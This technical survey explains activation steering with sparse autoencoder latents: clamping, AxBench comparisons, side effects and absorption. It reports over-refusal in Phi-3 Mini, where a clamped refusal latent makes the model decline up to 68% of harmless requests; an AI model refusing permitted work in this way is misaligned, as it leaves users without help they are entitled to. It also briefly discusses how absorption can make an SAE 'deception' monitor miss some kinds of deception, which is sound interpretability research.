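$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

Clamping a latent to $\alpha$ adds a multiple of one writing vector to the activation. The rest of the dictionary and the reconstruction error cancel out. If $\alpha$ equals the latent's current value, the activation doesn't change, however poor the SAE's reconstruction is. This avoids the damage caused by replacing the whole activation with its reconstruction.

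In the earlier example, the activation was (3, 4), and a latent with writing vector (0.6, 0.8) rebuilt it at a value of 5. Clamping that latent at 10 adds (10 − 5) × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the activation, giving (6, 8). If shrinkage lowers the latent's original value to 4.5, the reconstruction is (2.7, 3.6) and the error is (0.3, 0.4). Clamping at 10 then gives (6, 8) plus the error, or (6.3, 8.4). The formula gives the same result: (3, 4) + 5.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.3, 8.4).

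The vector (6, 8) is twice as long as the original. If the model rarely or never produces activations like this, its training did little to determine what the later layers do with them. The change can also weaken other information in the activation. For example, a second token with activation (4, −3) is perpendicular to the writing vector, so the latent is at 0. Clamping the latent at 10 turns the activation into (10, 5), which is about 11.2 long. Most transformers rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. If we scale (10, 5) back to the original length of 5, the component along the original activation shrinks from 5 to about 2.2.

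Plain vector addition is simpler. It adds the same multiple of a direction at every token, regardless of the latent's value, and the direction doesn't have to come from an SAE. The table compares the two methods on three tokens, for a latent whose reading and writing vectors are the same.

| Activation | Latent's value | Clamp at 10 | Add 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | 0 | (10, 5) | (7, 1) |
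| (3, 4) | 5 | (6, 8) | (6, 8) |
| (6, 8) | 10 | (6, 8) | (9, 12) |

Clamping makes the largest change where the concept is absent and no change where the latent is already at the target. Addition adds the same vector at every token, so it raises the latent even where it is already active. For a rare concept, the two methods are almost the same at first, because the latent is 0 on nearly every token and clamping there adds a constant $\alpha d_i$. They diverge once the steered model starts writing about the concept, because its own text then activates the latent.

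### Choosing a strength

Templeton and colleagues express strength as a multiple of the highest value the latent reached on the SAE's training data. They typically tried multiples between −10 and 10. A negative multiple subtracts the writing vector, even though the encoder never produces negative values. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically wrote nonsense, such as the same token over and over.

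In one set of experiments, researchers usually had to clamp a latent beyond its natural range to get an interesting effect. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related latents together, while clamping changes only one.

The best strength varies between latents, so it must be searched for. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tried twelve strengths for each latent and kept the one that best balanced producing the concept against writing plausible text. To collect data on many directions, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, instead increased each direction's strength until the model's prediction loss had risen by 0.5, so that all directions harmed its predictions equally.

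### What clamping did to Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known demonstration used the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. Clamping it to 10 times its maximum activation made the model describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for transport infrastructure to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. Neither result reveals much about how the model uses these directions, because anything that makes words about bridges more likely could have a similar effect.

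The code error latent is more informative because it affects whether the model treats code as broken, in both directions, which is harder to explain as a preference for certain words. It is active on bugs in several programming languages but not on misspellings in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model a correct function for adding two numbers and clamped the latent at 3 times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. They then gave it a version that should have crashed because of a misspelled variable, and clamped the latent at −5 times its maximum. The model gave 3 as the output of adding 1 and 2, as though the bug weren't there. With a slightly different prompt it rewrote the function without the bug, though they note that this result was sensitive to the exact wording.

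"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes a latent that is active on functions that add numbers, even when a function does so only by calling another one. The researchers clamped this latent at 5 times its maximum and asked the model for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. This is probably the most convincing of the demonstrations, because the latent's label predicts a specific wrong answer. There was also some evidence that the model uses the latent without clamping. When the model worked through code that did involve addition, the latent was among the ten with the largest estimated effect on its answer.

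These examples were all selected. Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge and transport latents because their meanings were straightforward, and they adjusted the strengths by hand. They did not report how often clamping a randomly chosen latent has the effect expected from its label.

The same applies to Templeton and colleagues' comparison with steering vectors made from examples. They took seven cases in which clamping an SAE feature had worked and built a vector for each concept from one or two examples with the concept and one or two without. The vectors worked about as well as clamping in two cases and failed in the other five. Because clamping had already worked in every case, the comparison could not have favoured the vectors. They also point out that the vectors might do as well or better with more examples.

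### Detecting a concept and producing it

Labels usually describe the texts that activate a latent, but steering depends on what the latent does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words to do with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. They also scored labels by intervention, measuring how much more likely a language model considers a label after reading the steered text. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than latents with high ones, so choosing latents for their high fuzzing scores could make steering slightly worse.

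Arad and colleagues turned this into two scores computable for any latent. Both start from the 20 tokens that the latent would promote most if no later layer intervened. The researchers find these tokens by applying the model's final conversion from residual stream to token scores directly to the latent's writing vector and taking the 20 highest scores.

The input score measures whether the latent responds to those same tokens. It uses up to 100 texts that strongly activate the latent, and equals the fraction in which the token with the highest activation is on the list.

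The output score measures whether strengthening the latent actually produces them. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and push the latent hard. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the push minus $P$ without it. Since the vocabulary is huge, the bracket is close to 1 for any highly ranked token, and the score is roughly the probability that the push gives to the token.

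Two latents from Gemma 2 illustrate the difference. The layer 8 latent has a list of variants of "primary". It is strongly active on that word (input score 0.82) but barely promotes it (output score 0.000005). When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified it, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The layer 22 latent has a list of variants of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

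The "primary" result makes sense because a language model predicts the next word. A latent that marks the current word as "primary" helps the model predict the word after it, which is often "school". Strengthening the latent therefore produces what usually follows the concept, although someone who had read only the label would expect the concept itself.

Arad and colleagues calculated input and output scores for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were typically high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were typically high in the last third. Latents in between tended to score low on both, and few latents in any layer scored high on both.

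Their selection rule discards latents with a low output score. To test it, they steered the model on 50 neutral prompts and counted how many tokens from the latent's list appeared in the next 20 tokens. Without selection, the average was about 0.5–0.6. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents and raised the average by around 0.4, and a threshold of 0.9 raised it to 1.1–1.4. Removing random latents made no significant difference. Within the later layers alone, the rule still raised the average from about 0.8 to 1.1–1.4, so the gain doesn't come only from avoiding early layers.

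This test is partly circular because the selection and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. A latent that makes a listed token likely after one prompt will tend to do so after others. AxBench is a fairer check, in which a language model judges the steered text for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. On its scale from 0 to 2, the rule raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The "2–3x" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to AxBench's published SAE scores, which were lower than those Arad and colleagues got without selection. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose latents failed the threshold.

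The rule could also discard useful latents. A latent that changes how the model evaluates code doesn't have to promote any fixed set of words, so Sonnet's addition latent might well have a low output score. It also comes from the model's middle layer, and both scores tend to be low in Gemma 2's middle layers. For word-like concepts such as "hair", though, a quick test of what a latent produces is clearly a better guide than its label alone.

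### Using an SAE to design a steering vector

Chalnev and colleagues measure the effects of steering more broadly. They steer Gemma-2-2B, collect the text it writes, and run that text through the unsteered model and an SAE. They then compare each latent's average value with its average on unsteered text to see what the steering changed. This method uses the SAE for measurement, and the steering vector can come from any source.

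In tests, some of the SAE's own writing vectors had effects much like the "primary" latent's. One latent is active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January", and steering with it produced the digits of years. Another is active on the word "say", and steering with it increased the activity of a latent for "hello".

They then used such measurements to design better vectors. They steered with 50,000 different directions, taken from a larger SAE, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects of a steering vector $v$ on all the latents:

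$$\hat{y} = vM + b$$

Column $M_j$ of the matrix $M$ describes how the effect on latent $j$ depends on the vector, and $b$ contains the effects that steering tends to have in any direction. Among vectors of a given length, the one with the largest predicted effect on latent $j$ points along $M_j$. From this they subtract the direction that would most strengthen the general side effects:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

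The formula does not explicitly penalize effects on other latents. Chalnev and colleagues think it works anyway because they had limited each direction to the same rise in loss. Directions with large side effects reached that limit at a lower strength, so they had a smaller measured effect on the target and get less weight in the fitted matrix.

They compared three methods on nine topics. A language model rated how well the text matched the topic and how coherent it was, and the score is the product of the two ratings at each method's best strength. The designed vectors averaged 0.360, vectors made from contrasting examples 0.217, and the SAE's own writing vectors 0.129. For London, the designed vector scored 0.538 and the writing vector 0.006, although both targeted the same latent. A latent can therefore be good at detecting a concept while its writing vector is poor at producing it.

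The test covered only models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and only 32-token continuations of "I think". Chalnev and colleagues also suspect that part of the rise in coherence may be an artefact, because the subtracted term fills the text with proper nouns, which the judge may have favoured. On the larger Gemma-2-9B the averages were closer, at 0.338, 0.253 and 0.218, and the vectors made from examples beat the designed ones on four of the nine topics. The method also depends on the SAE having a latent that matches the target topic. The larger model's SAE had none for London alone, so the researchers combined latents for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

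## How well steering with these directions works

The demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet showed that clamping a well-chosen latent can change what a model writes, but not how often this works or whether a simpler method would do as well. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests both.

### The AxBench results

AxBench covers 500 concepts in two of Google's open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from labels that a language model had already written for SAE latents, so each one has a latent that should represent it. The steered model gets ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with the concept, such as a request for a poem. A second language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and is fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

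$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any rating is zero, the whole score is zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples from their own experiments with this scoring. When they steered Gemma-2-9B with a latent for alcohol and asked it how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave this 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. When they steered with a latent for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. This scored 0 overall because it got 0 for the instruction, despite getting 2 for the concept. A model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the question would do badly on AxBench for the same reason.

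These are the average scores across both models:

| Method | How it brings in the concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | an instruction to include it | 0.894 |
| LoRA | a small set of extra weights, trained on examples | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | a vector made from texts with and without it | 0.239 |
| SAE | the latent with the matching label | 0.165 |
| SAE, chosen with labelled data | the latent that best detects it | 0.157 |

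Prompting did best by a wide margin. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that this baseline can seem unfair because the model was trained to follow instructions, but this doesn't matter to someone who just wants a poem about baseball. We learn more about SAEs by comparing them with difference-in-means, because both methods push the activation along a single direction and differ mainly in how they find it. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means, which was itself far behind LoRA. So a large part of the gap between SAEs and the best methods seems to come from steering with one fixed direction, and a better dictionary might not remove that part.

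The last row of the table tests whether bad labels explain the SAEs' poor results. Automated labels are often poor, so a latent labelled "baseball" may have little to do with baseball, while another latent in the dictionary fits it better. For each concept, Wu and colleagues therefore picked the latent that best separated texts known to contain the concept from texts known to lack it. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The dictionaries did have latents that detect most of the concepts, but choosing by label had picked the wrong ones.

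Steering with the better detectors was no more successful, at 0.157 compared with 0.165, so bad labels can't fully explain the low steering scores. It also means that people can't pick a latent for steering by checking how well it recognises a concept, the check most labelling methods rely on. For example, the latent for "primary" made Gemma write "school". The model might well use such a latent's direction when it predicts the next word. The low score only means that pushing along the direction doesn't make the model write about the concept.

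### The case that AxBench undersold SAEs

Arad and colleagues had already raised SAEs' AxBench scores by discarding latents with a low output score. Jørgensen and Hansen's May 2026 paper, which they describe as a partial rebuttal, also changes the labels, taking them from people instead of a language model. The labels are the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Jørgensen and Hansen ran posts from eleven forums through Gemma-2-9B and measured the fraction of each post's tokens on which a latent was active. If the fraction exceeded a threshold, they counted this as a prediction that the post had a certain tag, and they scored every combination of latent and tag by how accurate the predictions were.

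Their accuracy measure penalises false alarms heavily. For a tag that 1% of posts have, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. For each pair, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions. They used some of the answers to choose the strength and the rest to measure the score.

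On several forums, the selected latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. Prompting still did better. The method also worked at a layer and on forums that Jørgensen and Hansen had left out while tuning it, so the improvement isn't just due to the tuning. They did not manage to steer another model, Llama-3.1-8B, well.

The comparison with LoRA is weak, however, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on their own concepts, which are forum tags. They took its score from AxBench, where a language model wrote the concept labels, and forum tags are often simpler than those labels. Prompting also improved on the forum tags, and they suggest this is because the model understands simpler labels better. LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

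The two studies also test SAEs differently. AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well the SAE can steer towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with a huge number of possible pairs and keep the 50 that match best, which excludes concepts for which the SAE has no good latent before the test begins. Their result is good evidence that some latents steer well and that people can find them, but the particular concept somebody needs may not be among the 50.

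AxBench chose a strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one strength for all latents. The separate strength they chose for each latent, which they list as another difference, therefore can't explain the improvement, although their finer search may have helped a little.

The same paper also makes a fairer comparison, between SAE steering and prompting on the same tags. On the rating for including the concept, the gap between the two mostly closes, whereas it is large for randomly chosen latents with their original labels. If the new tags were only easier for the judge to recognise, the ratings for both methods would have risen, so the latents themselves must steer better. SAE steering still does worse than prompting mainly because it damages the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for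 research than in products.

Their most surprising finding is that the output score hardly mattered. Without that filter, they chose latents only by how well the latents detected a tag. That method had failed in AxBench, but here steering worked almost as well as with the filter. The strict selection may explain part of this. The detection rule may matter too, because even the lowest threshold required a latent to be active on more than 5% of a post's tokens. A latent for a single word like "primary" would rarely be active that often, but a latent for a general topic could be, and strengthening a topic latent seems more likely to produce text about the topic. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

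The judge in AxBench also makes mistakes. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a latent for Spain made the model write a code comment and a greeting in Spanish, but the judge scored the output 0 for the concept. Such errors probably lower the scores of several methods. A small trial with students found no clear sign that the judge favours one method over another.

### Do better labels mean better steering?

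AxBench compared latents within existing SAEs. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared whole SAEs to see whether those with more accurate labels also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five training methods and six levels of L0, from about 50 to 820. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model could predict from the labels which texts activate the latents. They also used AxBench's scoring to measure how well 100 random latents steered.

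They then took every pair of SAEs and checked whether the one with the better labels also steered better. Their statistic, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs where it did minus the share where it steered worse. It came to 0.298, which means the two rankings agreed for about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. τ was highest, at 0.54, among the SAEs with the lowest L0, and was indistinguishable from zero among those with an L0 of 320 or more.

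Label scores therefore help a little in choosing between two SAEs. Choosing good latents within an SAE is more useful, and Wang and colleagues propose a test for this that ignores labels. They amplify a latent and measure the change in the log probability of the model's most likely next token. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, its logarithm changes by 0.59. They prefer latents that cause a large change in either direction. The table gives the average steering scores for latents chosen by this test, by output score, and without any selection.

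| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in top token's probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Going by the scores in the table, the new test is about 30% better than the output score on average. The abstract gives the improvement as 52.52%, but that is the difference between two percentages, each measuring an improvement over no selection. The output score did better in three of the fifteen combinations of language model and training method. The comparison may overstate the new test's advantage, because Wang and colleagues divided the latents into tiers by the size of the change, tried steering with different tiers, and kept the best one for each SAE.

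Once they had selected latents by this test, τ fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. An SAE's average label quality therefore doesn't predict how well its best latents steer. The paper concludes more broadly that for the latents that steer best, interpretability is "at best irrelevant". But the label score is averaged over the whole SAE, while the steering score after selection comes from a small subset of its latents, so the test doesn't show whether those latents have good or bad labels.

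All the scores in the table are still well below AxBench's 0.615 for LoRA and 0.894 for prompting. The comparison is rough because the concepts differ, but selection roughly doubles a low score, and most of the gap remains.

### Effects nobody asked for

A steering score for one concept doesn't measure what else has changed in the model. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested for other changes in Claude 3 Sonnet by steering 29 latents related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. It measured the model's general ability mainly with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy barely changed for any latent between −5 and 5. It dropped sharply beyond that range, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. If the units are the same as in the earlier paper, the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, at a strength of 10, was outside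 the range where accuracy barely changed.

Within the safe range, some latents had the effects their labels suggest. Moving a latent for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But the same latent increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the latent about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A latent for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, even though that latent isn't necessarily active on texts about age.

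Steering with the latent for gender bias awareness made a model more biased, though it might seem a natural choice for reducing bias. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may overemphasise gender in its answers, and notes that a latent's label need not indicate the direction of its effect. Strengthening either of two latents less obviously about bias, one for "multiple perspectives and balance" and one for neutrality, tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The "multiple perspectives and balance" latent did so without lowering accuracy on that test.

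The measurements are noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question, and 29 latents out of millions is a small sample. In a limited experiment, they also tried changing the model's political answers with prompts and found about as many unintended effects as with steering, so side effects are not necessarily worse with SAEs than with other methods.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) show the damage to general ability more clearly in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more harmful requests. To find a suitable latent, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded the latents that were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They clamped candidates from this group at a high value and kept the one that increased refusals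 most consistently. The requests in the table come from the Wild Guard benchmark, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| System prompt about safety | 70% | 18% | 68% | 84% |
| Latent clamped at 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| Latent clamped at 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |

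Clamping at 12 made the model refuse nearly all the harmful requests, but also two-thirds of the harmless ones, and its mathematics score fell by more than half. The score fell because the model got more problems wrong; O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers. On MMLU, its answers also became strongly skewed toward option C.

The system prompt was less effective on these single requests, but it hardly affected the benchmark scores. It did slightly better than the stronger clamp against attacks that build up over several turns of conversation. These attacks succeeded 29% of the time with the system prompt, 33% with the latent clamped at 12, and 56% with neither.

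The damage seems to come from the steering itself, not from making the model more cautious. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by strengthening a latent for Western philosophy. Benchmark scores fell again, in some cases by more than with the refusal latent, and at one point the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering with a refusal latent in Llama 3.1 8B did similar damage, lowering accuracy on GSM8K from 79% to 61%. O'Brien and colleagues don't know the mechanism, but it may be the effect in the earlier example, where a large push along one direction left less of everything else in the activation after rescaling.

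O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a classifier to detect borderline requests and clamping the latent only for those, which might avoid much of the harm from steering. Their main results come from one fairly small SAE at an early layer, and a larger one might have a latent that controls refusal more precisely.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict which latents would cause side effects when used for steering, testing 300 latents in each of four models. Duan added each latent's writing vector to the activation and measured whether the effect on the model's predictions pointed the same way in different texts, and how many latents at a later layer changed relative to the size of that effect. Duan then tried to predict both measurements from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how close a latent's writing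 vector is to others in the dictionary.

There is a simple reason why this might work. For a small push of size $\alpha$ along the writing vector $d_i$, the change in a later latent $j$ is approximately

$$\alpha \, g_j \cdot d_i$$

where $g_j$ is the direction in which that latent is most sensitive to changes in the activation. If $d_i$ lies in a crowded part of the dictionary, it probably overlaps with the sensitive directions of many later latents, and pushing along it disturbs them all.

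The predictions did better than chance in all four models, though they were weaker in Gemma-2-2B. The facts that best predicted side effects differed from model to model, as did the benefit of using the predictions. Choosing latents by them made effects more consistent and disturbed fewer latents in GPT-2 small, but in Llama-3.1-8B it only reduced the number of disturbed latents. Duan used a push of only one unit on one token. The approximation above holds only for small pushes, so the predictions may not apply at the strengths where O'Brien and colleagues saw the worst damage.

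### Output language and reasoning strategies

SAEs have done considerably better than on AxBench in some recent applications, such as controlling which language a model writes in. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered three models with language-specific latents. In a translation task, the output was in the intended language 92% of the time, which was better than steering with individual neurons but slightly worse than prompting. On questions in several languages, steering controlled the language better than prompting did, and combining the two gave the best language control and the best answers. These results suggest that SAE steering can be a useful addition to a prompt even where it would work less well than the prompt if it replaced it.

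Steering a model towards an output language is probably easier than steering it towards most of AxBench's concepts. The choice of language affects nearly every word, so a constant push at every token is appropriate, whereas a constant push towards baseball competes with whatever the user asked about.

Most SAEs learn mainly from English text, which limits how well they can steer a model towards other languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares SAEs trained on English Wikipedia with otherwise identical ones trained on Wikipedia in many languages. Each steering vector is the difference between the average latent values for one language and for the others, so it combines many latents. The tests prompted a model in one language and steered it towards another. In Gemma-2-9B, the multilingual SAEs were better at both producing the intended language and preserving text quality.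 The improvements were smaller in Llama-3.1-8B. The language models were the same in both conditions, so whether an SAE offers a good direction for a language depends partly on the SAE's training text, not only on what the model represents.

The paper also proposes a way to choose the layer in advance. At each layer, the researchers calculate how much of the variation among the language vectors lies along one shared direction. If the share is high, the layer barely distinguishes between languages, and if it is low, the languages have little in common that would help the model write fluently after the switch. They steer where the share is one half, to balance what the languages have in common against what distinguishes them.

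Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and they often switch between strategies such as making a plan, going back to correct a mistake or checking a result by another method. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to steer models into a chosen strategy at a given point. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the last layer of two eight-billion-parameter models.

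They chose the latents in two stages. First they collected words typical of each strategy and kept only latents that strongly promote at least two of them. This removed more than 99% of latents and left a few dozen. They then steered with each of these on 50 mathematics problems and kept the one that worked best. A language model judged success by whether the steered text showed the strategy more clearly than an unsteered continuation.

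On new competition mathematics problems, this worked 76% of the time on average, compared with 62% for steering vectors from contrasting examples and 43% for inserting a written instruction into the model's reasoning. On science questions, the figures were 87%, 72% and 51%. Fang and colleagues report that redirecting a model that had gone wrong improved its accuracy by seven percentage points.

Here an SAE beats both prompting and vectors made from examples, the reverse of AxBench's ranking. The tests differ in several ways that favour the SAE. The judge here only checks for the strategy, while AxBench also takes points off for poor fluency or for ignoring the instruction. Fang and colleagues could pick the best of several dozen latents after trying them, but the competing method seems to have had one vector per strategy. And a model can more easily ignore an instruction inserted partway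 through a long chain of reasoning than one at the start of a short conversation.

The choice of layer also limits what the result shows about the model. Little or no computation remains after the last layer that could read the latent's direction, so steering there mostly raises some words' scores and lowers others' by fixed amounts. The model may then write "wait" or "alternatively" and switch to a new strategy because of what it has written. Steering with the latent still works better than directly raising the scores of the typical words, which worked only 41% of the time in mathematics. But it could succeed even if the model has no variable for backtracking that matches the latent.

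### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs have strong competition on most of the concepts in these tests, because people can already describe them. Researchers can ask for such a concept in a prompt. If they can collect examples, they can also use them to train LoRA weights or a steering vector directly for the task. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, so it would be a coincidence if one of its latents were also the best possible direction for the task.

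In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar negative results from trying to use SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Probes trained directly on the activations did better than probes that used a few SAE latents, particularly on kinds of requests missing from the training data. The team made SAE research a lower priority because of these results.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argued later that year that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Claude 3 Sonnet provides a modest example. Researchers had a long list of latents to try, and the ones that reduced bias most broadly were for balance and neutrality, without "bias" in their labels. After such a discovery, people can switch to another method, such as writing a prompt that asks for several perspectives, or collecting examples and training on them.

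The language and reasoning results count somewhat against a strict version of this view, because people knew those concepts in advance and SAE steering still did well. In the reasoning case, though, the SAE mainly supplied many candidate directions, and researchers found the useful ones by testing their effects on the output.

A latent that helps someone discover a pattern in a collection of texts is useful whether or not the language model computes with it. But if researchers present a latent as a discovery about the model, such as a sign that it is planning to deceive someone, the model has to contain a variable for that, and none of the steering scores measure whether it does.

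## What the training objective does not check

The standard SAE loss depends only on the activations and the SAE's weights, so it would be the same even if the later layers used the activations differently. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that methods that use only activations are therefore likely to find features of the activations, which describe the data compactly, instead of the features that the model's computations rely on.

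### Different models with the same activations

Suppose a layer's activations have two entries, which are equal and positive on every text in the training data. Each activation on those texts has the form $(c, c)$ with $c > 0$. The next layer computes $y = 2x_1$, which depends only on the first entry.

An SAE with one latent can rebuild all these activations exactly if its writing vector is (0.71, 0.71), because they all lie along that direction. To keep the example simple, let the reading vector be the same. SAE training would produce this latent whichever of the following functions the next layer computed:

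| Next layer computes | $y$ on $(c, c)$ | $y$ on $(0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | $2c$ | 0 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | $2c$ | 1 |
| $2x_2$ | $2c$ | 2 |

Only the model that computes $x_1 + x_2$ uses the latent's direction. But all three models have the same activations and outputs on the training data, so more data of the same kind would not help the SAE distinguish them.

Steering and ablation don't reveal the problem either. Take the model that computes $2x_1$ and the activation (1, 1), where $y$ is 2:

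- Adding one unit along the latent's direction gives (1.71, 1.71), and $y$ rises to 3.41.
- Removing the latent's contribution gives (0, 0), and $y$ falls to 0.

The latent therefore passes both tests. Suppose a new kind of text produces the activation (0, 1). The latent is active at 0.71, but $y$ is 0 because it doesn't depend on the second entry. Removing the latent subtracts 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, 0.5), which leaves (−0.5, 0.5) and pushes $y$ to −1. Someone who trusted the ablation would conclude that the latent had been adding 1 to the output, but the latent was active only because of the second entry, which has no effect on the output.

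The gradient of $y$, which lists how much $y$ changes per unit change in each entry, is (2, 0), which shows that only the first entry affects $y$. This gradient can be computed from the model, but standard SAE training never does so.

Two entries that are always equal are an extreme case. In real text, most concepts that occur together sometimes occur separately, and an SAE with enough latents might then separate them. But Apollo Research also gives an example in which the concepts vary freely. A model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A dictionary with a latent for each colour and each shape needs two active latents per object, while a dictionary with a latent for each combination needs only one. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations, and changing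 its strength probably wouldn't alter that.

The "blue square" latent would get an accurate label, and steering with it would make the model treat an object as blue and square. In that sense it is a coarser but still accurate description of the model's variables. A researcher might notice that the difference between the blue square and red square directions equals the difference between the blue circle and red circle directions, and guess that colour is a separate variable. But the activations would have this pattern even if the later layers read each combination as a unit, so the researcher would have to examine those layers to check the guess.

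The text used to train an SAE can also introduce features the model lacks. The online note with the "strategic deception" example gives the hypothetical case of a language model trained without Wikipedia and an SAE trained on that model's activations on Wikipedia articles. The SAE would probably find a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, although nothing in the model's training would have led it to set aside a direction for that format. Using the model's own training text for the SAE would help, but a model of limited size can't make use of every pattern in its data, and the unused patterns still affect the activations.

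The note also proposes testing whether someone can tell five real SAE latents from five made-up directions with similar properties. If the latents are features of the model, this should be possible using the model's weights and perhaps a single prompt, without the whole dataset.

### Absorption

SAEs can distort features even when the method's assumptions hold and the model represents every concept as a separate direction and activates few of them at once. One such distortion, absorption, occurs when a specific concept always comes with a more general one. For example, the word "short" always starts with S.

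Suppose the model has perpendicular directions for "short" and "starts with S", and both are present with strength 1 on the word "short". If each direction has its own latent, the L1 penalty is 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activation with a value, and therefore a penalty, of 1.41. This works only if the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", so training adjusts that latent's reading vector to keep it inactive there. The SAE ends up with a latent for words that start with S, except "short".

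*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports this case in Gemma-2-2B. One of the *Gemma Scope* SAEs has a latent that is active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word is active instead. The researchers trained a linear probe to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent's writing vector overlaps with the probe only about a fifth as much as the main S latent's does, but the latent is about five times as active on that word, so it contributes roughly the same amount of the S direction.

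They then tested whether this contribution affected the model. On prompts about the first letter of "short", removing the "short" latent did far more damage than removing any other latent. When they first deleted the probe's direction from the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the model apparently relies on the S direction for "short", as it does for other words, and the exception comes from SAE training.

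Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with four features. It recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in the latents for those two, and the other latents were unaffected. They proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. They also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

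Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases in which the general latent still fires but more weakly, or in which several specific latents fire in its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, extended the measure to cover both.

Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a monitor. The texts that activate a latent most strongly can all fit its label, but examining them doesn't reveal the cases it misses. For example, a latent for deception could be inactive on one kind of deception that has its own latent.

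### Hedging

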